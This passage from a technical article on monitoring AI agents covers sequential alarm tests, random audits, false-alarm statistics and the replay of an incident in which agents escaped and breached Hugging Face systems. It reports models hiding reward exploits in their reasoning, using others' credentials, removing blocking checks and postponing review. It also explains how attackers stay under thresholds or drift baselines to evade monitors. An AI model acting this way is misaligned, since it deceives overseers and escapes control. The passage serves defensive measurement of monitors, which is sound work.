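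Singh also proves a limit on harm for any attacker, including one who knows the rule and can see the gamblers' money. For at least eight planned tasks:

violations − p₀ × tasks done ≤ √(½ × H × (ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀) / (4p₀))) + 1

The limit exists because a violation rate far above p₀ would eventually make at least one gambler rich enough to set off the alarm. If no alarm has sounded, the rate can't have been that high for long. The table gives the limit when p₀ and α are both 5%.

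| Planned tasks | Limit on violations above the reference rate | As a share of tasks | Violations the reference rate allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12.4 | 52% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 25.9 | 26% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 292 | 2.9% | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,284 | 0.33% | 50,000 |

The excess grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so it becomes a small share of the tasks in a long deployment. But the number of violations that the reference rate allows grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Even if a normal agent never commits violations, a reference rate of 5% lets an attacker cause 50,000 in a million tasks. Lowering the reference rate, p₀, reduces this number, but the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds if p₀ falls below the agent's normal violation rate.

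The formula gives a very loose limit for rare events. For the company with a million runs a day, 10 of them normally unsafe, p₀ would be 1 in 100,000. The formula then allows about 112,000 excess violations a day, although a direct calculation shows that the monitor would stop the agents by the 34th violation. But to use the monitor, the company would need a reliable verdict on every run, which it doesn't have.

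### Singh's live test

Singh tested the monitor on 48 series of 24 banking tasks. The attacker was a language model that decided before each task whether to activate a fixed attack, and it could see the monitor's rule and current total. The comparison monitor had a single gambler who bet on a violation rate of 50%. Both monitors used 5% for p₀ and α.

| Condition | Violations per series | Tasks done, of 24 | Series stopped, of 48 |
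|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, no monitor | 12.00 | 24.00 | 0 |
| Attack, mixture | 3.81 | 12.21 | 45 |
| Attack, single gambler | 4.71 | 16.69 | 38 |
| No attack, both monitors | 0 | 24.00 | 0 |

The mixture reduced violations by 68%, but it also halved the number of tasks the agent completed. Without a monitor, half of all tasks led to a violation. At that rate, the 12.21 tasks completed under the mixture would produce about 6.1 violations, so stopping early accounts for roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 violations prevented. The other 2.3 or so were prevented because the attacker changed its behaviour, activating the attack on 68% of tasks under the mixture, compared with 99% without a monitor.

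The measured reduction is much better than the guarantee, which for 24 tasks allows more violations than the attacker caused with no monitor. But the attacker played imperfectly. Singh calculated that an ideal attacker would average 5.62 violations under the mixture and 5.92 under the single gambler, which would shrink the mixture's advantage from 0.90 violations to 0.30.

The absence of false alarms in 48 series is weak evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. The agent also committed no violations without the attack, so the test doesn't show how often the monitor would stop an agent that makes occasional mistakes. Singh has not released the code or the detailed records, so outsiders can't check the analysis.

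Shorter deployments benefit much less. When Singh replayed recorded series of four tasks, both monitors reduced the average number of violations only from 2.00 to 1.56. In one set of eight-task series, the mixture reduced it from 1.72 to 1.58. Many of these series ended before the monitor had enough evidence. This kind of monitor also cannot prevent the first violation, so irreversible actions still need a check beforehand.

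### Why one fixed alternative does worse

The single gambler wins money only if violations are common enough. With a reference rate of 5% and a bet on a rate of 50%, a violation multiplies the money by 10, and a task without one multiplies it by about 0.53. The logarithm of the money therefore grows on average only when violations occur in more than 21.8% of tasks.

If an attacker causes violations in 20% of tasks, the gambler therefore tends to lose money, and the alarm may never sound even though this is four times the reference rate. The agent commits 15 more violations per 100 tasks than it would at the reference rate, and the total excess grows for as long as it runs.

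The mixture includes a gambler who bets on a rate close to 20%, and that gambler's money grows by about 15% per task on average. In a deployment of 1,000 tasks, this gambler alone would need $20,000 to bring the average across all 1,000 gamblers to $20, which triggers the alarm. Reaching $20,000 takes about 71 tasks. The other gamblers also win some money, so the alarm usually sounds sooner.

Singh calculated the most excess violations an attacker could cause over 100 tasks in two simulated robot settings, where the reference rates were 22.5% and 45%. The maximums were 35.2 and 24.4 against the single gambler, compared with 13.7 and 14.5 against the mixture.

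The mixture's advantage is less clear when the attack matches the single gambler's bet. In the live test, the mixture prevented 0.90 more violations per series than the single gambler but completed 4.48 fewer tasks, about five for each extra violation prevented. Some teams would prefer the single gambler given that tradeoff.

### Training against the monitor

Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its training runs, and a monitor catches 90% of the cheating. If penalties eliminated exactly the cheating the monitor catches, the model would still cheat in 1% of runs, and the monitor's recall would fall from 90% to zero. A team that looked only at alarms would think it had solved the problem. Undetected cheating could also become more common, because it would still earn a high reward.

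NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's agents continued to exploit flaws in the reward but hid this in their written reasoning. The company warns that models may learn to hide misconduct if training penalises them for revealing it in their reasoning.

OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a misalignment monitor flags a training run, and it keeps that run in the training data. The monitor works separately, so training doesn't have to wait for each investigation. A false alarm takes up an investigator's time but doesn't teach the model to avoid harmless behaviour, so OpenAI can use a more sensitive monitor than it could if each flag changed the reward.

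The disadvantage is that misconduct can still earn a reward, so training may reinforce it until someone corrects the task or the scoring. Some pressure to hide misconduct may also remain. If a company trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms, it may select the one that hides its behaviour best. OpenAI explains its reasons for the practice, but NDTV Profit gives no figures on how well it prevents concealment.

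### Random and hidden checks

An attacker can't rely on staying below a threshold if some unflagged cases are also reviewed. According to Diario TI, OpenAI reviews a random 5% of the activity its probes don't flag, which tests the probes and also makes this kind of evasion less reliable. If each violation has an independent 5% chance of review, the chance that at least one is reviewed is 51% for 14 violations and 90% for 45. Random review is therefore useful against repeated harm but not against a single disaster.

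When violations are rare, random checks take many reviews to find each one the monitor missed. At the company with a million runs a day, the monitor misses one unsafe run a day. Reviewing a random 5% of the unflagged runs would add about 50,000 reviews a day and would include a missed unsafe run only once every 20 days on average. If an automated reviewer did these checks and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless runs it reviewed, it would add about 500 false alarms a day.

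Another option is to vary the threshold. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes periodically randomising the mean time between false alarms, so that some periods have few false alarms and others leave less room for undetected harm. Suppose harmless scores follow the same bell curve as in the earlier examples, and the threshold is 3 in half of the periods and 2 in the rest. The average false-positive rate is 1.2%, nine times the rate for a constant threshold of 3. A constant threshold of 2.26 would cause just as many false alarms. It would catch every score of 2.5 and miss every score of 2.1, while the random threshold would catch half of each.

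Hidden checks work only if the attacker can't tell when they are happening. Singh gave a language model hints about whether an assessment was still in progress, each right 80% of the time. On average, the model put the chance that the assessment had ended at 7% while it was running and 74% afterwards. The model caused 2.07 violations per series with these hints and 1.41 with meaningless ones. But some outcomes were missing, and under the least favourable assumption about them, the difference could be due to chance.

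### Several time scales

A team can run tests with different tolerances side by side, so that each limits harm that the others allow. The table again assumes that the attacker controls the scores and that harm equals the score. The slow CUSUM subtracts 0.1 instead of 0.5 from each score. In every row, false alarms are on average at least about 141,000 steps apart.

| Monitor | Most undetected harm in 1 step | In 100 steps | In 1,000 steps |
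|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 4.3 | 434 | 4,340 |
| CUSUM | 10.5 | 60 | 510 |
| Slow CUSUM | 38.7 | 49 | 139 |
| All three together | 4.6 | 54 | 144 |

To keep the total number of false alarms the same, each test in the combination has to raise a third as many as it would alone. This makes each test only slightly less sensitive, so at every time scale the combination performs nearly as well as the best single test for that scale.

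The slow test is also the most sensitive to harmless change. If the average harmless score rose from 0 to 0.2, the slow CUSUM in the combination would raise a false alarm about every 400 steps, and the faster one about every 8,700 steps. A rolling baseline would prevent these false alarms, but it would also remove the limit on slow harm. The team could instead send the slow test's alarms to a daily review, where a false alarm doesn't stop anyone's work.

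The slow test matters more in long runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a persistent agent has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after finding failures that its earlier tests had missed, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

### Memory across sessions

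If a cumulative test restarts with each session, an attacker can do a limited amount of harm in every session without raising an alarm. With the slow CUSUM from the combination, the limit is about 49 units of harm in a 50-step session, or 981 over 20 sessions. If the total carries over between sessions, the limit for the same 1,000 steps is 144.

Carrying the total over from one session to the next increases false alarms for people whose legitimate work always looks slightly suspicious, but not for users whose scores are normal on average. If a security engineer's harmless steps score 0.2 on average, the total tends to rise from session to session and causes a false alarm about every eight sessions. Restarting the test each session would prevent most of these alarms.

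A separate baseline for each user would help the engineer, but it needs the same safeguards as any rolling baseline, because an attacker could gradually shift what counts as normal. The team would also have to link sessions to the right person. If several people share an account, their scores add up to one total, and a harmless user may be flagged because of someone else's work.

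## How can a reduction in false alarms be shown not to hide real failures?

Every way of reducing false alarms can also remove real ones. If alarms fall by 90% after a change, the monitor may have become better at separating harmless runs from unsafe ones, or it may only have become less sensitive. The number of alarms is the same in both cases, so a team also has to measure the real failures the monitor now misses.

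### Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm budget

Suppose the company with a million runs a day adds a persistence rule to its monitor. False alarms fall from 1,000 a day to 100, and the share of unsafe runs caught falls from 90% to 75%. Without the rule, the same monitor at the strict threshold in the earlier cost table also raises 100 false alarms a day, but it catches 80% of unsafe runs. The company would do better to raise the threshold instead of adding the rule.

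A fair comparison allows two monitors the same false-alarm rate and then measures their recall and detection delay, as Kumar and colleagues did for CURA and a simple token count. The team should measure the results on harmless runs that it did not use to choose the thresholds.

For a fair comparison, both monitors also need the same amount of tuning. OpenAI found that monitors built on its model GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors built on two sister models, Terra and Luna. Diario TI reports that OpenAI attributes part of this advantage to instructions it had optimised for Sol, and that it published no detection rates.

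Average detection delay can mislead if it covers only the unsafe runs a monitor caught. Suppose one monitor catches eight unsafe runs after 5 steps each and a ninth after 45 steps, for an average of 9.4. Another catches the same eight after 6 steps each and misses the ninth, for an average of 6. The second monitor has the lower average, although it did worse on every run. A better measure is the share of all unsafe runs caught by a deadline, such as the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm.

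### Why a good ROC curve can mislead

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's recall against its false-positive rate at every threshold. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen unsafe run above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

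The AUC weights every false-positive rate from 0 to 100% equally, but a monitor for rare events is usable only when that rate is very low. Rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so perfect recall throughout that region adds only 0.001 to the AUC.

Suppose two monitors give harmless runs scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Monitor A's scores for unsafe runs average 2. Monitor B's scores average 5 for 60% of unsafe runs, but for the other 40% they have the same distribution as its scores for harmless runs.

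| False-positive rate per run | Recall of A (AUC 0.92) | Recall of B (AUC 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 64% |
| 1% | 37% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 58% |
| 0.001% | 1.2% | 46% |

Monitor A has the higher AUC, but B catches more unsafe runs at any false-positive rate below about 4%. At a rate of 0.1%, B would catch about six of the company's ten daily unsafe runs, and A would catch one or two. The company would still need another way to catch the 40% of unsafe runs that B can't detect.

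### How many harmless runs does a test need?

To compare recall at a very low false-positive rate, a team first has to know that the rate really is that low. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless runs is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nf). This falls to 5% when nf is about 3, so after n runs without a false alarm:

95% upper bound on the false-positive rate ≈ 3 / n

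Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 independent harmless runs with no false alarms. If one false alarm occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the same claim takes about 9,500 runs.

A good monitor can easily fail a test that allows no false alarms in 6,000 runs. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.01%, a fifth of the permitted maximum, it still has a 45% chance of raising at least one. A team could instead plan a test of 15,500 runs that allows up to three false alarms. This would support the same claim, and the monitor would have a 93% chance of passing.

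A team that needs 6,000 runs to check a target of 0.05% per run can't instead count the steps in 120 runs of 50 steps each. Errors within a run tend to cluster, because one misreading can affect every step. In the extreme case, where all the steps in a run get the same verdict, the team has only 120 independent observations, and the upper bound is 3 / 120, or 2.5%. Even if the steps were independent, a bound of 0.05% per step would allow a false alarm in about 2.5% of 50-step runs.

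Separate runs can be related too. If a team runs each of 60 tasks 100 times, a monitor that works well on those tasks may still fail on a new one. The team needs many different tasks, users and code repositories as well as many runs.

### Unsafe runs are harder to find

The same arithmetic applies to misses. If a monitor catches all of 20 independent unsafe runs, then at 95% confidence its recall could still be as low as 86%. If it catches all of five, its recall could be as low as 55%.

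*Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) describes this shortage as a general problem in monitoring for rare misbehaviour, where harmless examples are abundant and misaligned ones are few. In its spam and honesty tests, adding many harmless examples to a few positive ones generally worked better than training on balanced sets. But extra harmless examples don't make a recall estimate more precise, and a team that trains on an unsafe run can't reuse that run for testing.

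Testing both monitors on the same unsafe runs makes better use of the few available, because only the runs where the monitors disagree show which is better. Suppose that among 200 unsafe runs, a new monitor catches 12 that the old one missed, and the old one catches 4 that the new one missed. If the monitors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. So even 200 unsafe runs leave some doubt about whether a difference of four percentage points in the catch rate is real.

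The test is simpler if the change can only remove alarms, as when a second stage can cancel them but not add any. The team replays unsafe runs that the old system caught and counts how many alarms disappear. If none disappear in 59 independent runs, the team can be 95% confident that the change loses at most 5% of real alarms.

### What happens when people review only the alarms

Reviewing alarms is enough to count the false ones, but it can't reveal misses, because a missed failure raises no alarm. Suppose a change at the company cuts false alarms from 1,000 a day to 100 but also cuts recall from 90% to 50%. Reviewers used to find 9 unsafe runs among 1,009 alarms a day, and now they find 5 among 105. Precision has risen from 0.9% to 4.8%. Recall appears to be 100% both before and after the change, because the reviewers only know about unsafe runs that raised an alarm.

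The best place to look for missed failures is among the alarms that the change removed. There are about 904 of these a day, of which 4 are real. If reviewers checked a random 300 each day for two weeks, they would find about 19 real events. If they found none in those 4,200 alarms, they could be 95% confident that the change was removing fewer than one real alarm a day. To compare two unrelated monitors, the team can review everything that either one flags. This won't reveal unsafe runs that both miss, but those runs don't affect the difference between the two.

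### Auditing a random sample of the rest

To find events that no monitor flagged, someone has to check unflagged runs. OpenAI, for example, checks a random 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag. At the company, where the monitor misses one of the ten unsafe runs each day, the same sampling rate would give only a 5% chance of including the missed run.

The audit is more informative over a month. The monitor would miss about 30 unsafe runs in that time, and there is a 21% chance that the audit would include none of them. If the audit finds none, the monitor could have missed at most about 58 that month, at 95% confidence. Since the monitor caught about 270, its recall was probably at least 82%. If recall fell to 50%, the audit would have a 95% chance of including a missed run within 12 days.

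These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every unsafe run. With about 50,000 runs to check each day, the reviewer would have to be a program, and if it recognised only half of the unsafe runs, the audit would be half as effective. A reviewer that missed the same unsafe runs as the monitor would find none of the monitor's misses, however many runs it checked. OpenAI sends its sample to a language model, so the sample can reveal an unsafe run that the probes missed only if that model flags it.

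A team can find more misses by checking suspicious runs more often than others. OpenAI's *Research and Releases* page describes LASER, a tool that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most valuable data for evaluation. Suppose 60% of the company's misses are among the 10,000 runs that score just below the threshold. Reviewing all of those would take a fifth as many reviews as the 5% audit and include twelve times as many misses. The team would still need a random sample of the other runs, and it would have to weight each finding by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that a miss found in a 1% sample counts as about 100 misses.

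Users can also supply evidence that doesn't depend on the monitor. Researchers at OpenAI use reasoning models to search users' reactions for signs, including ones given unknowingly, that the deployed model did something wrong. This may help with ordinary conversations, but an agent that works unattended for hours gives the user little to react to.

None of these checks covers activity that never reaches the monitoring system. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks in July and August 2026 looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI. The monitor also started only when an agent returned control to the user, so an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to act. The two organisations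 tested the version in use before OpenAI expanded the system, and OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the problems.

If a monitor has 90% recall but checks only 90% of runs, it catches at most 81% of unsafe runs, assuming these are spread evenly across checked and unchecked runs. It catches fewer if agents can choose to work where the monitor doesn't check.

### Trial deployment without enforcement

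A team can run a new monitor on live traffic and record its alarms without acting on them, while the existing monitor continues to protect the system. Both monitors then see the same users and tasks, and the team gets a realistic count of the new monitor's alarms. Cunningham and colleagues measured their flag rate this way.

However, the existing monitor can make the comparison unreliable, because when it blocks actions, it can keep evidence from accumulating. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that safeguards that block actions limit what the company can learn about how its models would act without them. A trial in which the new monitor doesn't enforce its decisions also can't show how agents would respond to its refusals.

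Simulation can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI takes a recorded task and uses a separate language model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools, based on a snapshot of the code repository and the original tool calls. The agent can then act differently than it did in the recording. But inconsistencies in the imitation may reveal to the agent that the environment is artificial.

A trial may also contain few real failures. At the company's base rate, a month-long trial on 1,000 runs a day would probably contain none.

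### Harmless look-alikes and planted events

Look-alike cases test whether a monitor can distinguish harm from harmless behaviour that resembles it. A team can write pairs of runs that differ only in what makes one of them harmful, such as an authorised attack on a test server and the same commands run without permission.

Suppose a change to a monitor lowers the share of harmless look-alikes that raise an alarm from 40% to 10%, but also lowers the share of harmful cases that do so from 90% to 60%. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions of equal width, raising the alarm threshold by about one standard deviation would have had the same effect. The monitor is no better at telling the two groups apart, but a test on only the harmless cases would have shown a fourfold drop in false alarms.

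The false-positive rate on look-alikes is not the rate in production, which also depends on how common look-alikes are in real traffic.

Planted events are known unsafe runs that a team adds to live traffic. They can test the whole system, including whether the alarm reaches a person and whether that person recognises the problem. If the system catches 92 of 100 independent planted events, its recall on events of that kind is probably between 85% and 96%. If the team made all 100 from five templates, the estimate is much less certain.

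People tend to plant failures they have already thought of. OpenAI also gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for new ones by changing tasks and environments in response to what a model does. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards detect these failures. The auditors look for failures wherever they can find them, which may not be where failures normally occur, so the result isn't an estimate of recall in deployment.

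Artificial tests also become less reliable as models get better at recognising them. A model might behave better when it suspects a test, but OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being assessed respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. A planted test could therefore make misbehaviour look more or less common than it is.

### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

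A replay runs a monitor on the records of a past incident. In OpenAI's replay of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, described earlier, the monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. In the real incident, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity only on 19 July.

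The result is good evidence that the new system can recognise this attack from its records, but weak evidence about recall in general, because one success is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a recall as low as 5%. Many agents took part, but they coordinated through a shared message board, so their runs count as one incident. OpenAI also expanded the system after the attack, when it knew what such an attack looked like.

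The replay also cannot measure false alarms, because a monitor that flagged every run would have passed it. OpenAI could measure them by replaying several weeks of ordinary evaluations at the same settings and publishing the number of alarms.

The replay also assumes that an early alert would have led to action. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI believes its staff would have had enough time to intervene. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the real incident. A cybersecurity tool had alerted the company on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

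False alarms still limit when OpenAI's system can page people. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from most other work wait for office hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation, and a 30-hour warning could run out over a weekend before anyone read the alert. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the flagged activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

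Finally, the recorded agents couldn't react to the new monitor, and newer models may leave less evidence for it. The attack came from IM1, an internal research model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. A monitor that caught the attack partly by reading IM1's reasoning might miss the same attack by Astra.

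Live tests avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continually try to escape its isolated training environments and reach the internet. If OpenAI recorded which attempts raised an alarm and how quickly a person responded, it could measure recall and response time against current, adaptive models.

### What a monitor report should state

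- The false-positive rate per run, with the number of independent harmless runs tested and the 95% upper bound
- Recall at that same threshold, with the number of independent unsafe runs, given separately for real, planted and replayed events
- The share of unsafe runs caught before the harm became irreversible, counting misses as failures
- The number of alarms a day, the share that were real, and the time people took to respond
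- The estimated base rate and how the team arrived at it
- The share of activity that the monitor never checked
- The number of unflagged runs audited, how the team selected them, and the number of misses found
- The versions of the monitor and the AI system, the dates of the test, and whether blocking was switched on
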